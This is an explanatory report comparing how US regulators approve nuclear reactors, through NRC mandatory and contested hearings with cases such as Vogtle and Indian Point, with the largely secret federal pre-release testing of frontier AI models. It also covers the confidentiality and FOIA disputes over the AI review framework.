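# Public hearings, written findings and confidentiality in approving nuclear reactors and frontier AI models

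## What an approval decision is and why part of it may be kept confidential

An approval decision is an official decision that grants, limits or refuses permission to build, release or use a technology. Governments have long made such decisions about medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. More recently, the US government has begun to test some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models, before their developers release them. An approval decision is based on a record containing the application, the evidence, any objections and the analysis by the regulator's staff. The decision-maker may also issue written findings, which give a conclusion on each test that the law or policy sets, with the evidence and reasons for it.

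Most of the file on a US reactor is online, but for AI models the government has withheld both the results of its review and the rules. Some secrecy is reasonable in either case because a complete file could help a saboteur or a competitor, but it is hard to decide which parts to withhold.

### How the US licenses reactors and tests AI models

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency led by five commissioners, decides whether a company may build and run a civilian power reactor in the United States. The company can seek a construction permit and later an operating licence, or a combined licence that covers both. Its application includes a safety analysis report, which describes the proposed design, the site, hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or lessen their effects. If the application is complete enough to review, NRC staff accept it, a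 step known as docketing. They then carry out a safety review, which ends in a safety evaluation report, and an environmental review, which ends in an environmental impact statement, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. A standing panel of independent experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advises the commissioners separately, though a rule announced in November 2026 focuses its work on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Federal law also requires a hearing on a construction permit even when nobody objects. This mandatory hearing now takes place about 30 days after docketing under the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). Anyone who wants to dispute specific points must request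 a contested hearing, which is a separate, trial-like proceeding. Under a new rule, new contested hearings will start soon after the NRC admits a disputed point, while staff are still reviewing the application, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). At the end of the process, the NRC grants or refuses the permit or licence.

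Pre-release testing examines an AI model's capabilities and safeguards before its developer makes it available. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does much of the federal government's testing under agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what a model can do, including things the public version would refuse to do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added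 an arrangement for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" under a classified benchmarking process. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government jointly choose to receive the model early.

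The main legal difference is that a reactor needs a licence and an AI model does not. No company may build or operate a nuclear plant without the NRC's approval. Under section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, that part of the order cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats the arrangement as voluntary oversight short of licensing. The order also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so neither developers nor outsiders could rely on it to sue. Section 3(c) limits only the authority officials can draw from the order, so Congress could still require approval by statute.

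Comparing reactors with AI models therefore means asking what an AI approval would need if a government introduced one, and which parts of the existing reviews already resemble one. When the government designates a model as covered, it officially determines that the model meets a threshold, and the choice of trusted partners determines who may use a model first. The government has also gone beyond voluntary arrangements at least once. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required the developer Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further, arguing that the executive branch now in effect chooses which companies can release their products. Protect Democracy is not a neutral source, since it is a nonprofit group suing the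 government for the text of the review framework. But while that text stays secret, outsiders cannot check whether taking part is as voluntary as the order provides.

### The five parts of a decision

An approval decision has five parts, and a government can publish or withhold each one independently. The United States handles these parts very differently for nuclear reactors and frontier AI models.

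| Part | What it covers | Reactor licence | AI review under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | What the product has to satisfy | Public regulations | Public order; secret benchmark, threshold and framework |
| Evidence | Application, test results, objections, staff analysis | Mostly in a public online database | Assessments go to developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
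| Participants | Who applied, tested, objected or received early access | Public | Some developers public; trusted partners secret |
| Outcome | Approval, refusal or limits | Public | No duty in the order to announce which models are covered |
| Reasons | Why the evidence led to that outcome | Public safety and environmental reports | No duty in the order to write or publish any |

Ordinary institutions, too, can make one part of a decision public without the others. An American jury usually hears evidence and announces its verdict in open court, but it gives no reasons. A judge can publish a full opinion that relies on sealed exhibits.

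AI testing has also mixed disclosure with confidentiality. When NIST announced its new agreements in May 2026, it named the three developers (Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) and gave the number of evaluations so far, but did not identify the models or report the test results. The next month, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are right, the government began withholding evidence it had previously been willing to publish, while the developers' names stayed public. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. A good reason to withhold one of these kinds of information is not necessarily a good reason to withhold the others.

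The harm from secrecy also depends on what is kept secret. If the threshold is secret, critics cannot argue that it is too high or too low, and a developer who has not been told it cannot know what to aim for. If only the evidence is secret, critics can still argue about the threshold, but they have to trust that a model met it. If an agency publishes the outcome without reasons, nobody outside the agency can tell whether it judged carefully.

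### Three grounds for confidentiality

Governments usually defend secrecy in approvals on the grounds that the information is hazardous, is a trade secret, or is part of candid internal deliberation. Each ground protects a different interest and so justifies withholding different information.

Hazardous information is information that would materially help someone cause serious harm if it became public. For a reactor, an example is a detailed plan of how guards would respond to an attack. For an AI model, it might be a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards, or a working attack on widely used software that the model found during a test. The danger depends on what a reader could do with the material, regardless of who owns it or whether the developer consents to publication. This reason for confidentiality mostly applies to particular passages of the evidence. It rarely applies to the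 outcome, because knowing that a model passed or failed gives an attacker little to work with, although a report that a named product failed a named test might show an attacker where to look until the developer has fixed the fault. Whether it applies to thresholds is less clear. An official could argue that publishing a benchmark would let developers train their models to score below it, or would show adversaries what the government can and cannot measure. Both arguments are stronger for individual test questions than for a general description of the capability level that triggers review.

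Trade secrets and other confidential business information belong to the company that supplied them. Reactor vendors want to protect design details and manufacturing methods, and AI developers want to protect training methods and customer lists. The company can consent to publication, and the protection ends once the information is public. US law favours companies on this point. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* explains that the Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019) that business information can count as confidential without proof that its release would cause competitive harm. But the exemption covers only information obtained from outside the government, so it does not protect rules that an agency wrote itself. The existence of an unreleased model can also be a business secret, which may be a reason to keep an outcome confidential for some weeks, but only until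 the model is released.

Confidentiality for internal deliberation protects drafts, advice and recommendations that come before a decision. Officials may be less frank if they expect their early doubts to be published, and the public may mistake a rejected proposal for policy. In a case summarised by the legal website law.co, the broadcaster NPR sought recommendations that an agency had blacked out of a compliance report. The court let the agency withhold them because it found no evidence that the agency had formally adopted them as its final position. Once an agency adopts a rule or a set of reasons for an approval as its own, it can no longer withhold that text as deliberation, even if the memos that led to it stay private.

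An agency that wants to withhold a whole decision therefore usually has to combine grounds for confidentiality, and even together they can fail to cover all of it. The final reasons for the decision are the clearest example, because they are not deliberation and the agency can often write them without the dangerous detail or the company's secrets.

### Freedom-of-information law

The general US law on disclosure is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets any person ask a federal agency for its records. The agency normally has 20 working days to answer, and the requester can sue if it refuses. The Department of Justice's guide to the Act lists nine exemptions, four of which matter most here. Exemption 1 covers classified national-security information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Hazardous information generally has to fit under one of these two.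 They are an imperfect match for it, since officials can classify information that poses no danger and may not have classified some that does. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, legal advice and presidential communications.

An agency may remove exempt passages from a record, which is called redaction, but it must still release any "reasonably segregable portion" of what remains. For this reason, Department of Justice guidance in 1993 told agencies to review records portion by portion. Since 2016 an agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm the interest behind the exemption, and embarrassment is not enough. This requirement does not apply where the law forbids disclosure outright, as FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* sets out. In litigation the agency typically has to produce a Vaughn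 index, which lists each withheld record with a description and the legal ground for withholding it, so that a court and the requester can dispute the claims without seeing the contents.

The lawsuit over the AI review framework is a useful example. On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy asked the Commerce Department for the complete text of the framework (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026), and it sued on September 1. The first release was 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that redactions had removed almost everything except the names of two officials involved. On October 30, the government withheld another 30 records in full, totaling 60 pages, and claimed that it could not separate any passage for release. It did so despite a September agreement with the group, according to The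 Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The Vaughn index for those 30 records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises, shows how the grounds attach to different documents:

- The framework itself, seven pages dated July 31, 2026, is under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5.
- A seven-page draft executive order, which the government cites as its record on legal authority, is under Exemption 5 alone.
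- The remaining 28 records, 46 pages of correspondence that tells AI developers which trusted partners may have early access, are under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4. The government's explanation is that the names come from confidential customer lists.

The claim that the customer list is business information looks stronger than the claim of deliberative secrecy for the framework. A customer list is a standard example of business information, whereas an administration official had reportedly described the framework as complete by August 1. But the government can also invoke the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover an entire document, whether or not it is a draft. The claim that no part of the framework can be separated out for release is sweeping, given that the executive order had already disclosed the 30-day window, the confidentiality terms and the selection of partners.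 Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims as of early November.

Even a successful request can take a long time. *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the lawyer Marshall, reports that the federal backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025 and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. An AI model may have a successor by then. The Act also applies only to federal agencies, so the public can't use it to get test results that a developer never hands over to one. And it gives access only to records that exist, so if an agency approves a model without writing down why, no request can make it supply the reasons afterwards. By contrast, the NRC's staff have to write their safety and environmental reports before a reactor gets its permit, and the agency posts them online without needing a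 request.

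## The NRC's mandatory hearing and the dispute over keeping it

The mandatory hearing comes from section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which requires the NRC to "hold a hearing" on every application for a construction permit, after giving 30 days' notice. The NRC applies the same requirement to combined licences and to early site permits, which can approve a location before a company has chosen a reactor design. The Act does not define a hearing or set its scope, timing or procedure, and the NRC has used that latitude to change the hearing several times. For about six decades, the hearing's purpose was to check whether the agency's staff had reviewed the application properly, but the NRC abandoned that purpose in June 2026.

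### Why Congress added the requirement

In January 1956 a consortium of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, to build a reactor called Fermi 1 in Michigan. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that it lacked the information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The AEC refused to give Michigan a copy of the report, according to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Burns, 2023). It offered a copy to its congressional oversight committee if the committee would keep it confidential, but the committee declined. In August the AEC voted three to one to issue a provisional construction permit anyway.

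At the time the AEC had a duty both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee, wanted it to "do its business out of doors". His staff studied requiring a hearing on every application, even those nobody opposed, so that the public would learn about the safety questions. They thought an uncontested hearing would probably take a day or so. The AEC's general counsel, William Mitchell, warned that Congress would find such a requirement difficult to repeal if it stopped being useful. But the AEC muted its objections because the same bill contained an accident indemnity scheme that it wanted for the industry. The bill became law in September 1957. As a second remedy for the secrecy over Fermi 1, it also required the advisory committee to review each power reactor application and make its reports public.

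### How the hearing became a sufficiency review

The AEC first read the law as requiring separate hearings on construction permits, operating licences and significant amendments. Harold Green, a former AEC lawyer, wrote in 1968 that most of these hearings had been formalities in which only the applicant and the AEC's staff took part. Congress limited the requirement to the construction stage in 1962.

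By the time a hearing took place, the staff and the applicant had usually settled their differences over safety. The agency's licensing boards, panels of legal and technical experts, therefore assessed whether the staff's review was adequate to support a permit rather than examining the application afresh. The NRC calls this a sufficiency review. In its 2026 policy statement, the NRC stressed that the practice came from its own regulations and policy choices and that the Act had never required it.

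In 1971, a federal appeals court expanded the hearing by ruling in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* that the AEC could not leave environmental issues out of hearings that covered safety. The AEC responded by listing environmental findings that whoever presided had to make, including an independent weighing of the project's costs and benefits, according to the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026).

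Few companies applied for permits after the 1970s, and the NRC held only a handful of mandatory hearings over the next 30 years, according to *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis. When applications resumed in the mid-2000s, licensing boards presided at first, and then the five commissioners took over the hearings on combined licences. The public could read the filings and watch the hearings but could not take part.

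### The Vogtle hearing, step by step

The first combined licences the NRC ever issued went through this kind of hearing. In March 2008 Southern Nuclear Operating Company applied to build and run two reactors of the AP1000 design at its Vogtle site in Georgia. NRC staff spent about 31,000 hours on the review, contractors spent another 8,000, and the company had to answer more than 500 questions. The staff issued its final environmental statement in March 2011 and its final safety evaluation on August 9. The hearing then went as follows, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order*:

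1. On August 9 the staff also gave the commissioners a paper that picked out the novel and non-routine issues in the application.
2. On August 31 the commissioners sent written questions to Southern and the staff, who answered on September 13.
3. On September 27 and 28 the commissioners took sworn evidence at the NRC's headquarters in Maryland. Southern had 11 witnesses and the staff had 49. Panels of them gave presentations on topics the commissioners had chosen and then took questions.
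4. In October the commissioners sent more questions, and on November 1 the agency closed the evidentiary record.
5. On February 9, 2012, the commissioners issued an 85-page decision, with a dissent attached.

Some of the commissioners' questions were highly technical, such as how the staff had validated a computer model of the way soil and buildings would move together in an earthquake. Others were simpler, such as one about the site audits. A staff witness replied that the team had walked the site and seen the work to relocate pocket gophers, a threatened species in Georgia. The commissioners also asked whether the analysis of severe accidents covered several reactors failing at once, as had happened at Fukushima in Japan six months earlier. The analysis did not cover this because the staff's guidance did not require it.

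The longest exchange was about squib valves, which open when an explosive charge fires. The AP1000 relies on them to lower the pressure and let cooling water into the reactor during an accident. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had warned that periodically removing and firing the charges might not be a sufficient test for such critical parts. The staff conceded that the current industry code for inspecting the valves was insufficient but preferred to wait for a better one. In the meantime, it relied on Southern's commitment to use the lessons of valve testing in its inspection programme.

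The commissioners described the staff's work on the valves as rigorous, then added their own licence condition. Before loading fuel, Southern had to adopt a programme for the valves that included test-firing at least a fifth of the charges. Once the plant was running, Southern had to examine every valve at least every two years and take each one apart at least every ten years.

In their written decision, the commissioners found the staff's review adequate to support the five safety conclusions that the regulations require: that the application met the legal standards, that the NRC had notified the other agencies it had to notify, that there was reasonable assurance Southern would build and run the plant as licensed, that the company was technically and financially qualified, and that the licences would not endanger national security or public health. They also found the review adequate on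 every topic that had not come up at the hearing, without discussing those topics separately. On environmental matters, they checked the staff's work and also weighed the costs and benefits themselves, as the regulations required.

The vote was 4–1, with Chairman Gregory Jaczko dissenting. He agreed that the staff's review was sufficient under the rules in force before Fukushima, but he would not authorise the licences unless they required Southern to make all the safety improvements arising from the accident before the reactors started up. He argued that new regulations would not be enough, because the NRC often excuses existing plants from improvements that are not worth their cost, and because some plants had left known fire-protection and cooling problems unresolved for decades. He cited a licence issued in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, with conditions whose details the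 NRC worked out later. The majority answered that a condition requiring improvements nobody had yet defined would be too vague, and that the NRC could impose new requirements on Vogtle by order, as it could on any other plant. The NRC published both opinions, so readers could see why the commissioners disagreed, which they could not have learned from the staff's reports.

### What the hearings cost

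Most of the published cost estimates come from people who want to abolish the hearing, but the estimates are based on the NRC's own counts and forecasts of staff time. Stephen Burns, who wrote the Columbia University report with two others, is a former NRC commissioner who took part in the 2017 hearing on two proposed reactors at Turkey Point in Florida. The Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which also argues for repeal, converts the staff hours into person-years. *The NRC Needs Congress to Cut the Red Tape on Licensing Hearings* (Norman and Burns, 2024) estimates the cost of the hearing on Hermes 1, a test reactor.

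| Hearing | NRC staff time | Approximate NRC cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three early site permits, mid-2000s | 2,000–3,000 hours each (1–2 person-years) | $0.6–1.0 million each at 2024 rates | The applicant's costs; the licensing board's own time, over 1,000 hours each |
| Turkey Point combined licences, 2017 | 5,591 hours | $1.5 million | The applicant's costs; NRC lawyers |
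| Hermes 1 construction permit, 2023 | 1,500 hours (estimate) | $0.5 million | The applicant's costs |
| Future combined licences under the old format | 6,000–6,750 hours (forecast; 3–4 person-years) | $1.8–2.0 million | The applicant's costs |

Bowen and colleagues assume that an applicant spends about as much on a hearing as the NRC does, but they give no data for this. Even if the applicant's share doubles the cost, the total is small compared with the cost of the whole review. The Turkey Point hearing took about 6% as many staff hours as the safety and environmental reviews, and the Hermes 1 hearing took about 8%. The cost looks less reasonable compared with the length of the hearing itself, since the Turkey Point hearing lasted roughly four and a half hours.

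Delay probably matters more to applicants than fees do. Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre, estimated in 2023 that abolishing the hearing would save about half a year. It found that hearings held since 2009 had added between four and seven months, counting from the later of the staff's two final reports. This method counts the whole interval as delay caused by the hearing, even if other work was still under way. At Vogtle, for example, the decision came exactly six months after the final safety evaluation. But the amended AP1000 design on which the licences relied did not become final until December 30, 2011, so the NRC probably could not have issued them much earlier. Bowen and colleagues warn that 20 identical reactors would mean 10 years of cumulative delay, but that total adds up six-month delays that could run at the same time.

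### Whether the hearings changed anything

The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Union of Concerned Scientists, two advocacy groups, defended the mandatory hearing to Congress in 2016. They relied on a memo by the lawyer Diane Curran, who wrote that mandatory hearings had a "proven track record" of exposing weaknesses in the NRC staff's work, a claim that rests on three cases.

The first case is the early site permit for Clinton, in Illinois. The licensing board complained that parts of the staff's review contained too little technical information or reasoning to show whether the staff's conclusions had a reasonable basis. The board still recommended the permit. During the proceeding, the commissioners had told it that some of its demands on the staff went too far. The second case is North Anna, in Virginia, where a board criticised the "paucity of analysis" on environmental justice,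 and one of its members objected that the staff had not properly examined alternative sites. The commissioners agreed with him that the written account was too thin, but decided that the underlying review had been reasonable and told the staff to include more detail in future. The third case is the squib-valve condition at Vogtle.

Bowen and colleagues reply that none of these hearings altered the outcome or uncovered a new safety problem. According to the Idaho study, as summarised by JD Supra, the hearings had no effect on the NRC's licensing reviews. This seems right about whether applicants got their licences, but it is too strong about what the licences contained, because the Vogtle licences required valve tests that the staff had not proposed. Bowen and colleagues correctly point out that the advisory committee had raised the valve issue publicly beforehand and that the commissioners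 could have imposed the condition without a hearing. But the staff had read the same warning and decided that no condition was necessary, and the commissioners questioned and overrode that decision at the hearing. It is impossible to know whether they would have done so without one.

The Clinton and North Anna criticisms were mostly about documentation, which Bowen and colleagues treat as minor. Documentation matters more to outsiders, because a poorly explained review is hard to check even if the work behind it was sound. The hearing may also have made staff more careful, because they knew commissioners would question them in public, but none of these sources measures that effect.

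All three cases come from the early years of a new licensing process. Clinton had the first mandatory hearing on a new reactor project in over 20 years, and Vogtle received the first combined licence. By contrast, Turkey Point was the fifth AP1000 project the NRC licensed, and the commissioners asked about hurricanes, sea level and crocodiles but found nothing comparable. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that a second review is more useful for a new design or procedure than for one the NRC has handled before.

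### From the first repeal proposals to the 2026 policy

The AEC asked Congress to abolish the hearing in 1974, without success. In 2007 an NRC task force recommended asking again. It argued that later laws on open government and environmental review had already met the hearing's goals, and that the NRC, unlike the AEC, had no duty to promote nuclear power. Most of the commissioners agreed. One of them, Peter Lyons, thought the hearings were unlikely to produce new insights, because genuinely re-examining the staff's work would require a "shadow" NRC. Jaczko, then a commissioner, disagreed and called the hearing's oversight role "pivotal". The NRC sent Congress a draft bill in 2008, but neither chamber voted on it.

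The agency then tried to simplify the hearing. In February 2024 its chair, Christopher Hanson, asked the general counsel for options. The general counsel recommended that the commissioners decide on written submissions alone for first-of-a-kind designs and delegate the hearing to a senior official for later reactors of the same design. Norman and Burns report that either format could have produced a decision about two months after the staff finished its review. Nuclear News' *NRC approves simplified mandatory hearings* (2024) reports that in July the commissioners dropped oral presentations for power reactors but continued to preside themselves. It counts 21 mandatory hearings over the previous 20 years. The NRC used the written process for its next two construction permits, for the Hermes 2 test reactor and the Kemmerer 1 power reactor.

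That format did not last long. The ADVANCE Act, which became law the same month, gave the NRC two years from docketing to finish its hearings on certain combined licences. In May 2025, President Trump directed the agency to streamline its hearings in Executive Order 14300.

The NRC responded with a final rule in April 2026, effective May 15. It deleted the environmental findings that dated from *Calvert Cliffs*. The agency reasoned that the court had only required it to treat environmental issues the same way as safety issues, and its regulations had not specified any safety findings for these hearings since 2007. The rule also formally separated the hearing from the findings needed for a licence, so the hearing no longer had to come at the end. The NRC gave no figure for the savings, citing a lack of reliable data.

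The policy statement of June 8, 2026, used that freedom to replace the old hearing with a public meeting near the proposed site.

| | Vogtle, 2011–2012 | June 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the staff's final reports | About 30 days after docketing |
| Who runs it | The five commissioners | A staff facilitator, with at least one senior manager present |
| Who speaks | Staff and applicant, under oath | Staff, applicant and members of the public |
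| Question to decide | Was the staff's review adequate? | None |
| What it produces | Written findings, a licence condition and a dissent | A transcript and a summary, with answers to questions left open at the meeting |

Presentations typically take up to an hour, and public comments and questions up to three hours, with five minutes for each speaker at a time. People can send written comments for another two weeks. The policy applies to applications already under review as well as new ones, according to an NRC announcement (2026). It does not cover uranium enrichment plants, for which a separate section of the Act requires a more formal hearing. The NRC did not ask for public comment on the policy before issuing it. It said that it had often changed the procedure without doing so, and that the public could take part in each hearing.

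### The NRC's reasons and the critics' reply

The NRC mainly argues that the conditions of 1957 no longer exist. The United States now has 94 operating power reactors, a separate department promotes nuclear energy, and anyone can read applications and staff reports online. The NRC also calls a formal check on the staff "simply unnecessary", since the staff has the main responsibility for technical fact-finding when nobody objects and already consults the commissioners and the advisory committee on significant issues. Finally, the agency expects many new applications with strict deadlines and wants its staff to spend their time on the reviews themselves.

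These reasons would not apply to frontier AI models, because the officials who review the models have no comparable operating experience to draw on and the public cannot read the review file.

Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* objects that the hearing now takes place before the safety and environmental review exists, and that it produces no findings. The group, a critic of the change, also argues that the conflict of interest remains because, in its view, the NRC promotes nuclear power every day. The group wrongly suggests that opponents must wait until the review ends to request a contested hearing, since the NRC can announce that opportunity at docketing. But its main objection is correct, because a meeting held a month after docketing cannot test a review that the staff has barely begun. The NRC's position is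 that the review does not need to be tested at a hearing, and it does not claim that the meeting can do so.

The change helps the public by letting residents who know about local flooding or evacuation routes speak while the staff still has time to use what they say. At Turkey Point, the hearing came a year after both reviews had ended, and residents had no part in it. But speakers at the new hearing can respond only to the application, because the staff has not yet reached any conclusions. The staff also need only take their comments into account "as appropriate".

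Without the mandatory hearing, the commissioners no longer have to state publicly whether they think the staff's review was good enough, unless someone brings a contested case. The staff will still publish its safety and environmental reports, and the NRC must still make the findings its regulations require before it grants a licence. A disagreement like the one over squib valves might still become public through the advisory committee's reports, or the commissioners might settle it in private.

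The policy also makes no exception for new designs, where the evidence for a second review is strongest. This goes further than some critics of the old hearing had proposed. The general counsel's 2024 plan would have kept the commissioners in charge for first-of-a-kind designs. Bowen and colleagues suggested that after repeal the commissioners could still use public meetings to judge whether staff reviews were adequate, concentrating on the most important cases.

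### The repeal bills

Two bills in the current Congress, H.R. 5549 in the House and S. 1757 in the Senate, would remove the mandatory hearing for reactors and enrichment plants. Neither had passed when Morgan Lewis described them in June 2026, and each will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027. Representative Spartz's discussion draft, the *Nuclear Regulatory Modernization Act of 2026*, dated July 13, would let the NRC issue a permit or licence without a hearing if no affected person had asked for one and the NRC had given 30 days' notice.

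For reactors, repeal would now save much less than previously estimated, because the estimates were based on a procedure the NRC has already dropped. Repeal would mainly remove the duty to hold the new public meeting. The Spartz draft would still let a future Commission hold hearings voluntarily. If Congress leaves section 189a alone, a later Commission could restore the sufficiency review with another policy statement, the same way the NRC ended it.

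## How opponents contest a reactor licence

The contested hearing is now the main way for an outsider to get a reasoned ruling on a specific objection to a reactor. The NRC's June 2026 policy on mandatory hearings did not change contested hearings, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor (2026), but a separate rule published on November 3 sets deadlines for them. An opponent must request a hearing on time, show a personal stake in the outcome, submit at least one contention that passes the admission tests, and then argue it before a licensing board.

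### Notice and standing

When a company submits a reactor application, the NRC makes a copy public and usually decides within 30 days whether to docket it, according to *Agency Rules of Practice and Procedure* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The applicant must also send a copy to the head of the local municipality or county. The NRC then publishes a hearing notice, which opens the period for requesting a hearing. Opponents watching for the application can therefore start reading it before that period begins.

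A petitioner must first show standing, which means a concrete injury that the licence could cause and a favourable ruling could prevent. For a new power reactor, licensing boards generally presume standing for anyone who lives within about 50 miles. An organisation usually qualifies through a member who lives nearby and authorises it to act. The state, local government and any federally recognised tribe whose land contains the site need not prove standing. Boards have also had the power to admit someone without standing who could help them reach a sound decision. They have rarely used this power, known as discretionary intervention, according to the law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026).

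Standing also matters after the hearing, because in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court held that only a party to the NRC's proceeding can challenge the resulting licence in court.

### The tests for a contention

Standing alone does not get anyone a hearing. The petitioner also needs at least one admissible contention under section 2.309 of the NRC's regulations, which belongs to the eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability* for contested cases. For an ordinary licence application, the petitioner must:

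1. state the specific issue of law or fact in dispute;
2. briefly explain the basis for the contention;
3. show that the issue is within the scope of the proceeding;
4. show that it is material to a finding the NRC must make;
5. set out the supporting facts or expert opinions, with references to the documents behind them;
6. show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by pointing to the disputed parts of the application or to required information that is missing.

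A contention that fails any of these tests is inadmissible. For example, a board would reject an unsupported claim that a reactor could not survive an earthquake. It might admit a claim that a particular chapter of the application used the wrong soil data, if a geologist explained why the error mattered. The NRC tightened the tests in 1989 to keep out contentions with little factual support.

A petitioner also cannot challenge the NRC's own regulations in a contention without first getting a waiver, which boards seldom find justified. Someone who thinks a safety standard is too weak has to ask the agency to change the rule instead. The hearing therefore examines whether an application meets the published standards, and opponents need to be able to read both the standards and the application to meet the sixth test. Nobody outside the government and the developers could write such a contention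 about a covered frontier model, because the threshold and the test results are secret.

### Evidence, decision and appeal

An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board normally has three independent judges, one lawyer and two technical experts. The agency's staff are usually a party to the case and often side with the applicant, so the regulations separate the employees who argue a case from those who advise the commissioners on deciding it.

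After admitting a contention, the board oversees an exchange of relevant documents. In most reactor cases, the parties then file written expert testimony and propose questions to the judges, who do most of the questioning. A more formal, trial-like procedure gives lawyers more scope to cross-examine. The applicant has the burden of proof on safety issues, but the opponent must first produce enough evidence to put the issue in dispute. Public filings go into an online hearing docket.

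Many contentions never reach this stage. If an opponent complains that the application lacks an analysis and the applicant supplies one, the board can dismiss the contention as moot. The parties can also settle, or, if they do not dispute any important fact, the board can rule without a hearing.

Otherwise the board issues a written decision with findings of fact and conclusions of law. The losing party can ask the commissioners to review the decision, and they can decline the request, or uphold or reverse the decision. If the board rejects a petitioner's request entirely, the petitioner can appeal immediately.

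### New York's challenge at Indian Point

In 2007 Entergy applied to renew the licences of two reactors at Indian Point, about 25 miles north of New York City. The NRC published its hearing notice on August 1, and New York State filed its petition on November 30, after the agency extended the deadline. One of the state's contentions, eventually numbered NYS-12C, concerned the cost of cleaning up after a severe accident.

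The environmental review for a licence renewal considers changes to the plant that would make a severe accident less likely or less harmful. Analysts compare the cost of each change with the damage it would probably prevent, so if they underestimate the damage, a worthwhile improvement can look too expensive. New York argued that Entergy had underestimated the time and cost of decontaminating a dense metropolitan area. Using values from older NRC studies of other plants, Entergy had assumed in its model that even heavy decontamination would take 120 days.

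The board admitted the contention in July 2008. New York then revised it several times as Entergy and the NRC staff produced new versions of their analysis. The board heard the experts in October 2012, and in November 2013 it ruled against the state, finding the model's inputs reasonable. New York asked the commissioners to review the ruling. In May 2016 they reversed it (CLI-16-07) and told the staff to add calculations with different cleanup times and costs. The staff published these in a 2018 supplement to the environmental impact statement.

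The contention changed the environmental review but did not stop the renewal. New York settled with Entergy in January 2017, with Entergy agreeing to close the plant by 2021, and the NRC renewed the licences in September 2018.

New York's case took almost eight and a half years from petition to the commissioners' ruling, including about two and a half years on appeal after the board's decision. That seems to support complaints about delay, although the delay did not shut the reactors, because federal law keeps an existing licence in force while the NRC considers a renewal application filed in time. The commissioners found the cleanup figures inadequate after both the staff and the board had accepted them. The state got the figures re-examined because it could pay lawyers and accident-modelling experts for years.

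### How often opponents succeed

The best available figures on hearing requests are the NRC's forecasts for its new rule, reported by Gayed (2026) in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an investment newsletter that quotes the rule at length. The agency expects 15 proceedings a year to draw hearing requests. It expects boards to grant requests in about 60% of those proceedings and about a third of the proceedings to reach an evidentiary hearing.

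These figures count proceedings, and one admissible contention is enough to get a hearing. Petitions often contain several contentions, so boards probably admit less than 60% of individual contentions. The forecast covers licence amendments and other cases as well as new reactors, and it does not measure how many opponents win.

Opponents rarely block a licence. They succeeded at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, where several advocacy groups argued in 2008 that a proposed third reactor would be under foreign control, which the Atomic Energy Act prohibited. The French utility EDF then owned half of the company behind the project and became its sole owner in 2010. The board ruled the applicant ineligible for a licence in August 2012, the commissioners let the ruling stand in March 2013, and the company withdrew its application in 2015. But the NRC staff had concluded in 2011 that the ownership was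 unlawful, so the project might have failed without the contention. The same contention would probably fail today. Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* reports that in April 2026 the NRC moved to exempt members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, including France, from the restriction.

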